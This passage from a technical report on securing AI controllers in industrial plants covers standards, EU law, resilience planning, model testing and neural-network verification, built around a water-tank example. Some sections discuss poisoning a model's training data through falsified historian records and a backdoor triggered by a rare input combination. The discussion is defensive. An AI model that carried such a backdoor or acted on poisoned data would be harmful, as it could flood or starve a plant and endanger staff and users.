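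The ETSI standard's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Developers must release cryptographic hashes so that others can check a model's components. Operators must limit the AI's permissions to what it needs and test the system before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard only recommends using independent security testers and treating a major update as a new model that needs fresh security tests. It does require developers to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, which partly makes up for this, but it doesn't define a major update.

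The standard also requires AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, but it sets no figures. An assessor would have to decide whether a reading 0.6 m below the tank's true level counts as an unexpected input, and how far the AI may overfill the tank before it fails the requirement. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformance, but the physical limits have to come from the plant.

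### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance most specific to AI in plants is a joint document published on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it in collaboration with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, five technology companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. Some of the technology companies sell security products for plants, although the agencies state that they endorse no product.

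The guidance is voluntary. It creates no legal duties, overrides none, and has no certificate or audit attached. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn its risks, train staff, and find out how the supplier develops and maintains it.
2. **Consider whether AI suits the plant.** Compare it with established technology, protect the data it uses, and question suppliers.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Assign responsibility, include AI in existing security reviews, test it, and check which regulations apply.
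4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Monitor the AI, keep people involved, and plan how the plant will work without it.

Under the second principle, CISA wants owners to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before they consider AI. In its invented example, the AI that predicts generator failures must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, with few false alarms. The tank's owner could set a similar test by writing down how much more electricity the AI must save than a simple timer that fills the tank at night. Without such a figure, nobody can judge later whether the AI was worth the extra risk.

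The guidance states that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. The agencies argue that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. This is strong language for agencies from seven countries to agree on, but its scope is unclear. The same document counts conventional PLC programs and some safety instrumented systems as forms of AI, so the warning can't apply to everything it calls AI. The warning plainly covers language models, but it may or may not cover a small learned model that detects one kind of fault.

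The agencies also write that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with deploying AI in IT environments, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. They still list three ETSI documents as leading standards and tell owners to judge how far each applies to their plant. One was the April specification, and ETSI adopted its replacement, EN 304 223, five days after the guidance came out.

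NIST may fill part of this gap. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, announces a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for infrastructure operators. The profile would help operators turn their needs into requirements that suppliers can act on, including predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. The examples suggest a good understanding of industrial plants. One is a monitoring system that watches for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", which are close to a validated operating range.

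So far the profile is only a plan and contains no requirements. In April, Sheh and Stanley asked readers to report sources of confusion and existing policies that need reinterpreting for AI, so NIST was still collecting the problems then. As of June 2026, the project page for NIST's *Concept Note* had an invitation to join a mailing list but no mention of a draft.

### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

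The EU AI Act is binding, and its heaviest duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can fall into that category. It can be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or be such a product itself. It can also have a listed use, such as serving as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure.

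McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, sets out three conditions for the infrastructure route:

- The provider intends the AI to be a safety component.
- The AI helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A government has designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

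The same product may therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. Chemical plants aren't on the list, so a column like Yokkaichi's in Europe would be high-risk only if it qualified through the product route.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only optimises performance, automates work or adds convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

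The tank's AI is meant to save pumping energy, so its purpose doesn't make it a safety component. The consequences of its failure might, depending on the plant. A bad decision endangers nobody if the tank holds clean water and a separate safety system stops the pump. But if the tank holds solvent and the main protection is the AI making cautious decisions, a failure could start a fire. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a similar case from the draft, in which an AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

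The draft is more lenient for infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald reports that it excludes two examples from the high-risk category: an AI that forecasts demand to optimise a power grid where other systems handle safety, and a maintenance tool for gas pipelines whose existing safety systems work independently. But the draft was written before the July law, and the final guidelines may have to give more weight to the danger of a failure. Either way, an independent safety system helps to keep an optimiser out of the high-risk category. This is a sensible incentive to keep safety systems separate, but it also means that the high-risk rules will probably not apply to most plant optimisers.

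The exclusion for cybersecurity is harder to apply. Under the draft, AI that only provides cybersecurity isn't a safety component of infrastructure. So an AI that monitors a power grid's network for intruders is outside the category, while one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to protect its stability is inside. Many detectors that monitor physical readings could do both jobs with the same calculations, and their legal status would depend on the purpose the provider declares. The exclusion is also hard to apply to an AI that cuts network links in response to an attack, as Ghanem's simulated defender might. If a wrong cut could endanger people, the July wording may put that AI back in the category.

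According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, several linked agents count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, and human approval doesn't change the classification. An owner therefore can't avoid the rules by adding an "accept" button. The draft EU guidelines won't be binding even when final, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* expects authorities to use them as a benchmark.

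### Later deadlines and exempt systems

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to apply from August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The main reason the EU gave for the delay was that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

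Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling that model under the exemption as long as the design doesn't change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which will matter to many publicly owned water utilities.

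The exemption could discourage improvements. Suppose a company installs a high-risk AI system in November 2027. If it keeps that model, it has no new duties, but if it switches to a much better design, it needs a full assessment. It is less clear whether routine retraining would also require one, because new data can change the system's decisions, but a supplier could argue the design is the same.

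When the rules apply, a provider of infrastructure AI carries out its own conformity assessment. It has to manage risks, check its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration, which proves less than an independent certificate but puts a named company on record and gives an authority something to investigate after an accident.

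### Four other sets of rules

Several other laws affect industrial AI without being mainly about it.

| Rules | Who has to comply | The duty that matters most for AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Fix security flaws throughout the support period, normally at least five years |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators of energy, water and other important services | Manage the security risks that come from suppliers |
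| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery | Have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour |
| NERC CIP standards | Owners and operators of the large North American power grid | Authorise and record changes to control-system software |

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start in December 2027. A backdoor in a model would probably count as a flaw that the supplier has to fix, because an attacker can exploit it, but drift wouldn't, since it needs no attacker. Five years of support is short for equipment that runs for 10 to 15 years. Under the July law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so suppliers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

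Under the NIS2 directive, a water company that buys the tank's AI has to consider how the supplier protects its update channel, even if the supplier itself is too small to be covered by it. Each EU country writes its own law to carry out the directive, so the details vary.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Its wording fits safety components that keep learning in service better than models frozen after training, whose status is debatable. The European Union has also moved most AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery don't exist yet but that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full.

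The NERC CIP rules are mandatory for the companies they cover, and regulators can fine those that break them. Recording software changes would help an investigator find out which model was running when a grid controller made a bad decision, but only if the company treats a new model file as a software change. A company that logs updates to the inference program but lets the model retrain itself would miss the changes that retraining makes to the model.

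### The case for compliance

The strongest practical argument for rules is that they set a minimum level of security. The summer's attacks on US water systems involved default passwords, which owners could recognize as a problem without expertise in AI security. A small utility with one part-time technician is unlikely to work out its own security requirements, but a short mandatory list could protect it from the easiest attacks, which also threaten any AI it installs.

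Rules also assign responsibility. An industrial AI can involve a model developer, an automation vendor, a cloud host and a plant owner, and after an accident each can blame the others. ETSI sets separate duties for those who develop the AI, those who run it and those who control its data. Under the AI Act, a customer who turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one becomes the provider, and the original supplier must give them technical documentation, information about known ways the system fails, and access for testing.

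However, a supplier can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose models have a strong incentive to include such a statement in their terms, which would leave the plant owner fully responsible for the system with little information about the model.

Finally, laws can change suppliers' behavior when individual customers can't. One water company is unlikely to persuade a global vendor to support its software for five years, but the vendor has to do so if it wants to sell in the EU. Customers outside the EU may benefit too, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

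### The case against relying on it

Compliance evidence usually describes a fixed version, while AI models change. If engineers retrain the tank's model every three months and an assessment takes six, the plant will have replaced the model before the assessment ends. Owners could retrain less often, but drift would make the model worse. A better solution is to assess a range of permitted changes in advance, along with the tests each new version has to pass. This works for routine retraining, but not when a supplier replaces the whole design.

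Critics also object that many schemes check process more than outcome, which is true of ISO/IEC 42001 and partly true of ISA/IEC 62443. This isn't always a weakness, because dangerous failures should be so rare that an assessor can't wait and count them. Even IEC 61508 relies on the development process for software. Process evidence becomes misleading when nobody has shown that the process leads to good results. Engineers have decades of experience connecting the two for conventional software, but very little for learned models in plants.

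Rules also lag behind technology. The AI Act's infrastructure rules will apply more than three years after the Act took effect, and TR 5469 still has no successor that contains requirements, more than two years after its publication. Some of this delay is useful, because a rule written in 2023 might have required methods that engineers have since abandoned. Meanwhile, owners are already connecting AI to pumps and valves and have to decide for themselves what is safe enough.

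A subtler problem is that companies can design products around their legal category instead of the hazard. Under the AI Act, a product's classification depends heavily on the purpose its provider documents. A provider that calls its product an "efficiency assistant" may avoid the safety component label, at least until an authority examines what would happen if the product failed. The Act's test of whether failure would be dangerous limits this tactic, but only if someone does the analysis honestly.

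### Do regulated operators have fewer incidents?

If compliance works, regulated operators should suffer fewer or milder attacks than similar unregulated ones. There is little public evidence that they do. The July attacks hit small US water systems, which face much lighter federal cybersecurity rules than the large power grid. This is consistent with regulation helping, but power companies also tend to be larger and to employ security staff, and the attackers were looking for exposed PLCs wherever they could find them.

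There are also too few serious incidents for a simple comparison of regulated and unregulated plants. Waterfall counted 57 attacks with physical effects for 2025. If half of the world's plants were regulated and regulation cut such attacks by a third, the expected split would be about 34 attacks on unregulated plants and 23 on regulated ones. But if regulation had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in nearly one year in five. Several years of data would help, but the rules and the attackers' methods would change in the meantime.

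Comparing regulated and unregulated operators is even harder because regulated operators often have to report incidents while others don't, so a successful rule could appear to increase the number of attacks. Operators also don't always follow the rules that apply to them. For example, most of the US agencies that the Government Accountability Office reviewed still hadn't finished their OT inventories. A study that classed all these agencies as regulated would mostly measure the effect of a requirement that most of them hadn't yet met.

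No comparison is possible yet for AI components, because no attack on a plant's own AI has been confirmed. Researchers could learn more by comparing frequent minor events, such as safety trips, gate refusals and unauthorised model changes, at similar utilities before and after a rule takes effect. Plants already record most of these events, but operators have few reasons to publish the records.

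## Resilience requirements and running without the AI

A compliance audit can show that a plant had the required protections when the auditor visited. Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions running, and to restore the rest, after those protections fail. Staff test it by switching something off and recording what still works and for how long. For the tank, an auditor might look for a written procedure for running the pump without the AI, while staff testing resilience would switch the AI off on a weekday morning and see whether users still had water that evening.

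A plant can meet formal resilience requirements and still struggle to run without the AI, or the reverse. A certified plant may have nobody on the night shift who has ever run the pump by hand, while a small uncertified utility may manage for a week with a float switch and a logbook.

### Choosing what has to survive

Staff first decide which functions can't stop. The tank must supply its users without flooding the site, but it doesn't have to save electricity. Saving electricity is the AI's only job, so the plant can lose the AI without losing anything essential, provided nothing else has come to depend on it. Such dependencies are easy to overlook. For example, the maintenance team may have started scheduling pump repairs around the AI's demand forecast.

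Each essential function needs a recovery time objective, which is a time limit for restoring it. With no inflow and maximum demand, a tank at 3 m runs dry in 25 minutes, so staff need to be able to get the pump running another way within that time. Keeping the level at 3.6 m or above would give them at least 30 minutes, but the AI would have less room to shift pumping to hours when electricity is cheap.

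Few owners seem to have done this for AI. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarises a survey that two security vendors sponsored. Only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity.

### Designing out the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, developed a method for functions whose failure would be intolerable. Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) starts from the assumption that a capable attacker will get in. It has four steps:

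1. Choose the few events that the organisation could not accept.
2. Map the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in each event.
3. Work out how an attacker could use them to cause it.
4. Change the design so that the event can't happen, or so that staff can stop it in time.

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is the broader practice of considering digital sabotage from the start of a design, when adding a pipe or a smaller pump is still cheap. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, found that 29 per cent of respondents' organisations used one of these approaches in their continuity planning.

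Suppose the unacceptable event for the tank is a flood. Engineers add an overflow pipe that starts at 4.4 m and can carry away 0.06 m³ per second before the level reaches 4.5 m. The pipe has no valve, sensor or software. Even if the AI, the gate, the PLC and the level gauge are all wrong at once, the excess water still drains away.

The pipe has to drain somewhere suitable. If staff take half an hour to stop the pump, 108 m³ of water may pass through the pipe, which a storm drain might handle. Solvent would need a basin of at least that volume. The pipe also protects only against the flow its designers planned for. If somebody installs the larger 0.08 m³/s pump without enlarging the pipe, the level could keep rising at 2 mm per second.

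Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) notes that the CIE initiative has released a database of such engineering measures and calls many of them "unhackable". Waterfall sells security hardware, but the word is reasonable for a pipe, since no network message can close it. A person can still block the pipe, so somebody has to inspect it. The pipe also does not prevent a water shortage, but engineers could add a mechanical float valve that opens a gravity-fed supply when the level falls below 1 m.

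### Running without the AI

A degraded mode is a planned way of running with less equipment or worse performance. The tank needs several such modes because an incident may affect more than the AI.

| What has failed | How the plant runs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | The fallback controller holds a steady level | The saving in electricity |
| The AI and the control system | An operator at the pump reads a mechanical gauge | Also remote monitoring, most alarms and staff time |
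| The pump | Users draw on stored water | Supply, after 25 minutes at maximum demand |

Staff need to be able to isolate a suspect AI without making things worse. When they unplug the inference server and its commands stop, the PLC should switch to the fallback controller rather than keep following the AI's last command, which may have been full inflow. Staff should also block the update channel, or the cleaned server may download the same bad model again.

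CISA's zero-trust guide advises owners to authorise particular people in advance to disconnect systems. Operators and security staff should also agree which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. CISA's guidance on AI also advises plants to include AI in their incident response plans.

Running the pump by hand for 48 hours at maximum demand would take about 154 starts and stops. This assumes the operator runs the pump at full inflow until the tank level reaches 4 m, which takes 12.5 minutes, then stops it until the level falls to 1 m, which takes 25 minutes. A few people working shifts could do that for one tank, but a technician who looks after six sites could not. If demand falls to zero and the operator stops the inflow two minutes late, the plant only wastes some water through the overflow pipe, but without the pipe the level would reach 4.72 m.

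### Restoring a model and its data

To restore ordinary control software, staff need a clean copy and a way to install it. CISA recommends backing up operating system settings, applications and their licences, control logic and data, and keeping licensed engineering software on site. Staff should test the backups on a development system or, if they have none, at least check the files' hashes or compare the files with the running code. Some controllers allow only offline backups and others allow none, so paper records of the control logic may be useful. Christopher found that 66 per cent of organisations had backup, recovery or failover procedures specifically for OT, but only 33 per cent tested or simulated recovery.

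An AI component is harder to restore because an intact backup may contain a model that was already corrupted. Suppose engineers retrain the tank's model every January, April, July and October on the previous 12 months of historian records. In November they discover that somebody has been falsifying the demand figures, and the earliest false figure they can find dates from May.

The July and October models were trained on false records, so both are suspect. The April model looks clean if the falsification began in May, but staff can't confirm that date if the backups they used for comparison go back no further. The January model is safer in that respect, but its training data predates a housing estate that opened in March. Older models are less likely to be corrupted but more likely to suffer from drift. If the plant keeps only its two latest models, it has only the suspect ones and will have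 to train a new one.

The false records also remain a danger after staff remove the suspect models. Unless somebody corrects or deletes the records, they will stay in the 12-month training window until the following November and affect every model trained before then.

The tank's physics can help find them. Suppose a record shows users drawing 0.02 m³/s for ten minutes while the pump was off. The level should have fallen by 1.2 m. If the historian shows a steady level instead, at least one of the records is false. This won't work if the attacker also edited the level records to match. Staff would then need a copy that the attacker couldn't change, such as the records the plant sends out through its data diode, provided the receiving computer never overwrites old data. Customers' water meters would also help check the totals.

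An inference server that rejects old version numbers, so that attackers can't reinstall a faulty model, will also reject the April model. To restore it, engineers would have to sign it again under a new version number, and they should practise this before an emergency. For a language-model agent, staff also have to clean its document store and any saved notes, since a false maintenance note would mislead the restored agent just as it misled the original.

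### Deciding when the AI may return

The AI saves money, so managers will want it back quickly. It is easier to resist that pressure if the plant has set its conditions in advance. For the tank, they might be:

- Staff know how the corruption happened and have closed that route.
- They have traced the training data to a date they trust, or rebuilt it from independent records.
- The restored model has passed the same tests as a new one.
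- The fallback controller is working and ready to take over again.

Someone outside the team that runs the AI should decide whether to restart it, and the model should restart in advisory mode. Investigators don't always find the cause, so the first condition may be impossible to meet. In that case, the owner could rebuild the server from scratch, replace every password and signing key, and bring the AI back with tighter limits. If an overflow could hurt someone, leaving the AI off would be more sensible.

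A good fallback controller lets a plant keep running well while operators check the AI model before restoring it. This is probably the best argument for having one, since operators whose plant loses money every hour without its AI will be tempted to restore a model nobody has checked properly.

### What the resilience frameworks require

Three widely used documents cover most of these steps, though none was written for industrial AI.

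| Document | Main content | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-160, volume 2 | Engineering goals and techniques for systems that can survive an attack | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover | US federal agencies, under a 2017 executive order; voluntary for companies |
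| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Risk assessments, resilience measures and incident reports | EU governments, and the operators they designate under national law |

The four goals in NIST's volume 2 are to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. Its 14 techniques include redundancy (spare equipment) and diversity (equipment that works differently). On the tank, a second server running the same model provides redundancy and the fallback controller provides diversity, but only the fallback controller helps if the model is corrupted.

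The Cybersecurity Framework is less technical. Under its "recover" function, organisations should check the integrity of backups before using them and confirm that restored systems work normally. The owner of an AI component could reasonably read this as covering the training data, although the framework doesn't state this explicitly.

The EU directive has the most legal force. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities in 11 sectors, including energy, drinking water and food, but not chemicals as such. Most designated operators must assess their risks within nine months of being notified, and their other duties begin after ten months, so many will have until about mid-2027. Operators must prepare for accidents, natural disasters and sabotage, and plan how to restore the service. The directive leaves cybersecurity to NIS2, so a water company may plan for a flooded pump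 room under the directive and for a cyberattack that floods it under NIS2, even though the same safeguard, such as an overflow pipe, would help with both.

There is some evidence that regulation reduces harm more than it reduces the number of incidents. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. However, the numbers are small: if all 330 respondents answered, about 73 had an incident, and only about six of those incidents posed a risk to safety or reliability. Regulated companies may also have bigger budgets, which could explain some of the difference.

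### How many plants could run by hand

The most quoted figure on manual operation comes from SANS Institute's ninth annual survey, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS surveyed 696 practitioners and that only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central SCADA or DCS control. Another 34 per cent said they were partially capable, and 40 per cent didn't know.

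The largest group of plants hadn't found out whether they could cope with the situation SANS described, so the result doesn't show that 85 per cent can't. Not knowing is itself a problem, but a test can solve it. SANS also asked about a much worse situation than losing an AI. A plant that withdraws its AI normally still has its PLCs and screens, so far more than 15 per cent could probably manage that. An attack that took out the AI and the control system together would be closer to what SANS described.

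In 2023, 56 per cent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said they had a documented, exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. A plant can have such a plan and still be unable to follow it for 48 hours, so comparing this figure with the more recent one doesn't show that plants have got worse.

Security leaders were much more confident than practitioners, though they were answering a different question. In a smaller sample, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems after a full compromise of their office IT, and the other 62 per cent expected to manage temporarily with manual controls. Few had tested this belief. Only 14 per cent reported routine technical validation, and only 58 per cent required plant managers and front-line staff to take part in exercises.

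The 15 per cent figure soon reached policymakers. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, argues that operational resilience should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations on basic security, AI-enabled defence and resilience during disruption. Companies that sell OT security products founded the coalition, so it has a commercial interest in more spending. One founder, Claroty, also sponsored the SANS survey, according to Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). This is a reason to read the survey's wording carefully, but the advice to prepare for failure doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

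The security consultant John Strand raised a more practical objection to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. He said that the coalition's advice was good but 15 or 20 years late, and that owners can't easily replace or even isolate many old systems. He is probably right about old controllers, but an AI component is often the newest thing in the plant, and the owner can insist before installation on a way to disconnect it.

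### Whether a fallback is worth its cost

Maintaining a fallback costs money every year, and the plant may never need it. The fallback also degrades over time as valves seize, instructions go out of date and operators lose skills they don't use. A fallback that nobody has tried for five years may be worse than none, because managers will take risks on the assumption that it works.

A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid shows the value and limits of manual operation. That December, attackers opened circuit breakers at three electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the substations still had working manual controls and they knew how to use them. The attackers had also damaged control equipment, so the companies ran parts of the grid with limited automation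 for months.

A ransomware attack in March 2019 disrupted the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but output at its extrusion business, which shapes the metal, initially fell to about half the normal level. At some plants, retired workers came back to help run the equipment the old way. Other plants may not be able to rely on retired workers. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

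Regular practice is the obvious answer to decay. An earlier SANS survey, reported by SecurityWeek, found that organisations that tested their incident response more often were more confident of running in manual mode. In the 2026 survey, 46 per cent of organisations that tested at least annually and had fully integrated OT into their continuity plans expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 per cent overall. Both results are self-assessments, and well-run plants may simply test more. SANS also advises plants to rehearse with the operators who would run manual mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

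Practising with the fallback controller on the tank would use little extra energy. If the AI cuts pumping energy by 10 per cent and staff use the fallback one day in every 30, the average saving falls to about 9.7 per cent. Staff would find out every month whether the fallback works and get new figures on how much energy the AI saves. On the same day, they could run the pump by hand for an hour, with the safety system and the overflow pipe in place.

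After more than four years of AI control at Yokkaichi, some newer staff may never have adjusted the column by hand. Practising on the live column could spoil product, so a simulator would be a better place to start. Other processes change too fast for anyone to run by hand. Their owners should instead rehearse a safe shutdown and restart, and store enough product to supply customers while the process is down.

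## Testing an AI component before it is given control

A good fallback limits the damage from a bad AI component, but it is better to find the fault before the component controls any equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to test first on equipment set aside for the purpose, where crude models let engineers try many versions quickly, then on more realistic systems outside production, and on the live plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The guidance doesn't define "sufficient", and a component that may fail only once in several years needs a surprisingly large amount of testing.

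### From old records to the live tank

The easiest test uses recorded data. Engineers run the AI on historian records from after its training period and compare its demand forecasts with what users drew. If a forecast is 0.005 m³/s too high for a whole 15-minute plan, the tank finishes at 4.45 m instead of 4 m. Engineers can find poor forecasts and absurd requests this way, but they can't learn how well the AI controls the tank, because the recorded levels resulted from the old controller's decisions. If the AI had added more water at 6 a.m., every later reading would have been different.

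In a simulation or digital twin, the AI's choices change the level of a simulated tank. Engineers can try events that would be too dangerous or too rare on the real tank, such as a burst main or a sensor that freezes at full inflow. The results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it still models the old 0.06 m³/s pump after the plant has installed a 0.08 m³/s one, the AI may pass and then fill the real tank a third faster than expected. Before the test, engineers should feed recorded flows into the simulator and check that it reproduces the recorded levels.

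The next stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects the real PLC and inference server to a computer that simulates the tank and its sensors. It can expose faults in the connections, such as an AI that sends litres per second to a PLC that expects cubic metres. It also tests timing. If the fallback controller takes 75 seconds to shut the inflow instead of 60, a request for full inflow that the gate admits at 4.14 m could raise the level to 4.59 m. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up tests that don't need physical effects. Neither real nor virtual controllers will help engineers find a worn valve or a blocked pipe at the plant.

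In silent running, the AI receives live readings and logs its decisions, but nothing acts on them. Engineers see how it handles late and missing data, and how often the gate would have blocked its decisions. The drawback, as with recorded data, is that if the existing controller holds the level near 3 m, the AI may go months without having to make a decision at 4.3 m. The six-month review at Yokkaichi partly avoided this problem because the column responded to the settings that operators accepted.

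Finally, the AI gets control within a narrow range while staff watch. Suppose the AI may not fill the tank above 3.5 m. If it wrongly keeps the pump at full inflow at that level and nobody draws water, the tank reaches its limit in 167 seconds. The fallback controller needs 60 of those seconds, so staff have 107 seconds to react, compared with 23 at 4 m. This stage is the first real test of the AI and the tank together, but an emergency may not occur during it.

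| Stage | Result that should stop the component |
|---|---|
| Recorded data | A forecast error above 0.005 m³/s over any 15-minute plan |
| Simulation | A level above 4.5 m in any scenario with the gate working |
| Real controllers, simulated tank | A handover to the fallback controller that takes more than 60 seconds |
| Silent running | A dangerous request that nobody can explain, or more gate refusals than the preset number |
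| Limited control | A trip of the safety system, or an operator having to take over |

The team should write these conditions down before testing starts, since it is easy to excuse a bad result once the project is late. If a component fails, the team should repair it and restart testing from the first stage, because a change that fixes one decision can make others worse.

### What a clean record proves

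Suppose an AI component fails dangerously at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

λ ≈ 3 ÷ n

The upper limit for SIL 1 in continuous use is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a component meets it, engineers need 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 34 years at one plant. One such failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

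Put another way, a clean record supports a claim of at most one failure in a third of its length.

| Time without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on failures |
|---|---|
| 35 days, the length of the first Yokkaichi trial | One every 12 days |
| 3 months | One a month |
| 4 years | One every 16 months |
| 34 years | One every 11 years |

The Yokkaichi controller's true failure rate may be far lower than the bound. But even if a single model ran for all four years without a failure, the bound would still be more than eight times the SIL 1 limit. The three-month row matters for any plant that retrains its model every quarter, because if engineers count each new model as a new component, none will have a record longer than three months.

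Ten identical tanks could accumulate 300,000 hours of operation in 3.4 years. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time could do it in 12.5 days, but those hours are evidence only about failures that the simulator can reproduce.

All these figures assume that test conditions match the conditions of use. Weather and demand make that assumption doubtful, and it fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. The calculation therefore limits only the rate of accidental failures, not deliberate ones. Suppose a combination of level, demand and temperature that occurs naturally once in a century triggers a backdoor in the tank's model. The model will probably pass a 34-year test, but an attacker who knows the combination can falsify the three readings and cause the failure the next day.

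Counting failures is more useful for events that engineers can repeat quickly. If the fallback controller takes over correctly in all 300 trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. At one minute each, the trials take five hours with the real controllers and the simulated tank. They should cover the levels, flows and network delays that engineers expect at the plant, because 300 repeats of the easiest handover would give very little evidence about harder ones.

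### Proving what a neural controller can do

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every case within stated limits, rather than testing a sample of cases. For a neural network that controls a plant, the verification software alternates between two calculations.

Verification software first bounds the network's outputs over a region of inputs. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple curves, so the software can carry a range of values through each step instead of a single number. For example, if a network sets a tank's inflow once a minute, the software might find that for any level from 3.0 to 3.2 m, the inflow will be between 0.01 and 0.03 m³/s.

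The software then computes every state the process can reach before the next decision. The level is lowest if it starts at 3.0 m with the smallest inflow and the largest demand, which lower it by 0.06 m. It is highest if it starts at 3.2 m with the largest inflow and no demand, which raises it by 0.18 m. After one minute, the level must be between 2.94 and 3.38 m. The software repeats both calculations from this wider range. If the range stays below 4.5 m for an hour, no starting level in the region can lead to an overflow within that hour.

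The ranges tend to grow too wide because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. For example, the network might request 0.03 m³/s only when the level is below 3.1 m, and at most 0.02 m³/s above that. If the software splits the region at 3.1 m and treats each half separately, the highest calculated level after a minute falls from 3.38 to 3.32 m. More splitting gives tighter ranges but takes longer. If a range crosses the limit, the tool has to report the result as unknown, because the bounds may be loose and the controller may still be safe.

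### What current tools can verify

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a friendly competition called ARCH. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 control problems on the same hardware. No network had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table leaves out one of the four tools, immrax, because its developers changed the problems so that the network acted continuously instead of at intervals.

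| Problem | Network | Variables in the process | Time covered | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car in front | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 6 | 5 s | 0.5 to 3.2 s |
| Steer a simple vehicle to a target | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 4 | 10 s | 7 to 11 s |
| Steer a robot round an obstacle, standard training | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | 135 s and 412 s; one tool failed |
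| The same, trained on ranges of inputs | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 to 22 s |
| Raise a quadrotor to a set height | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 12 | 5 s | 33 s and 58 min; one tool failed |
| Approach another spacecraft safely | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 4 | 40 s | No tool succeeded |

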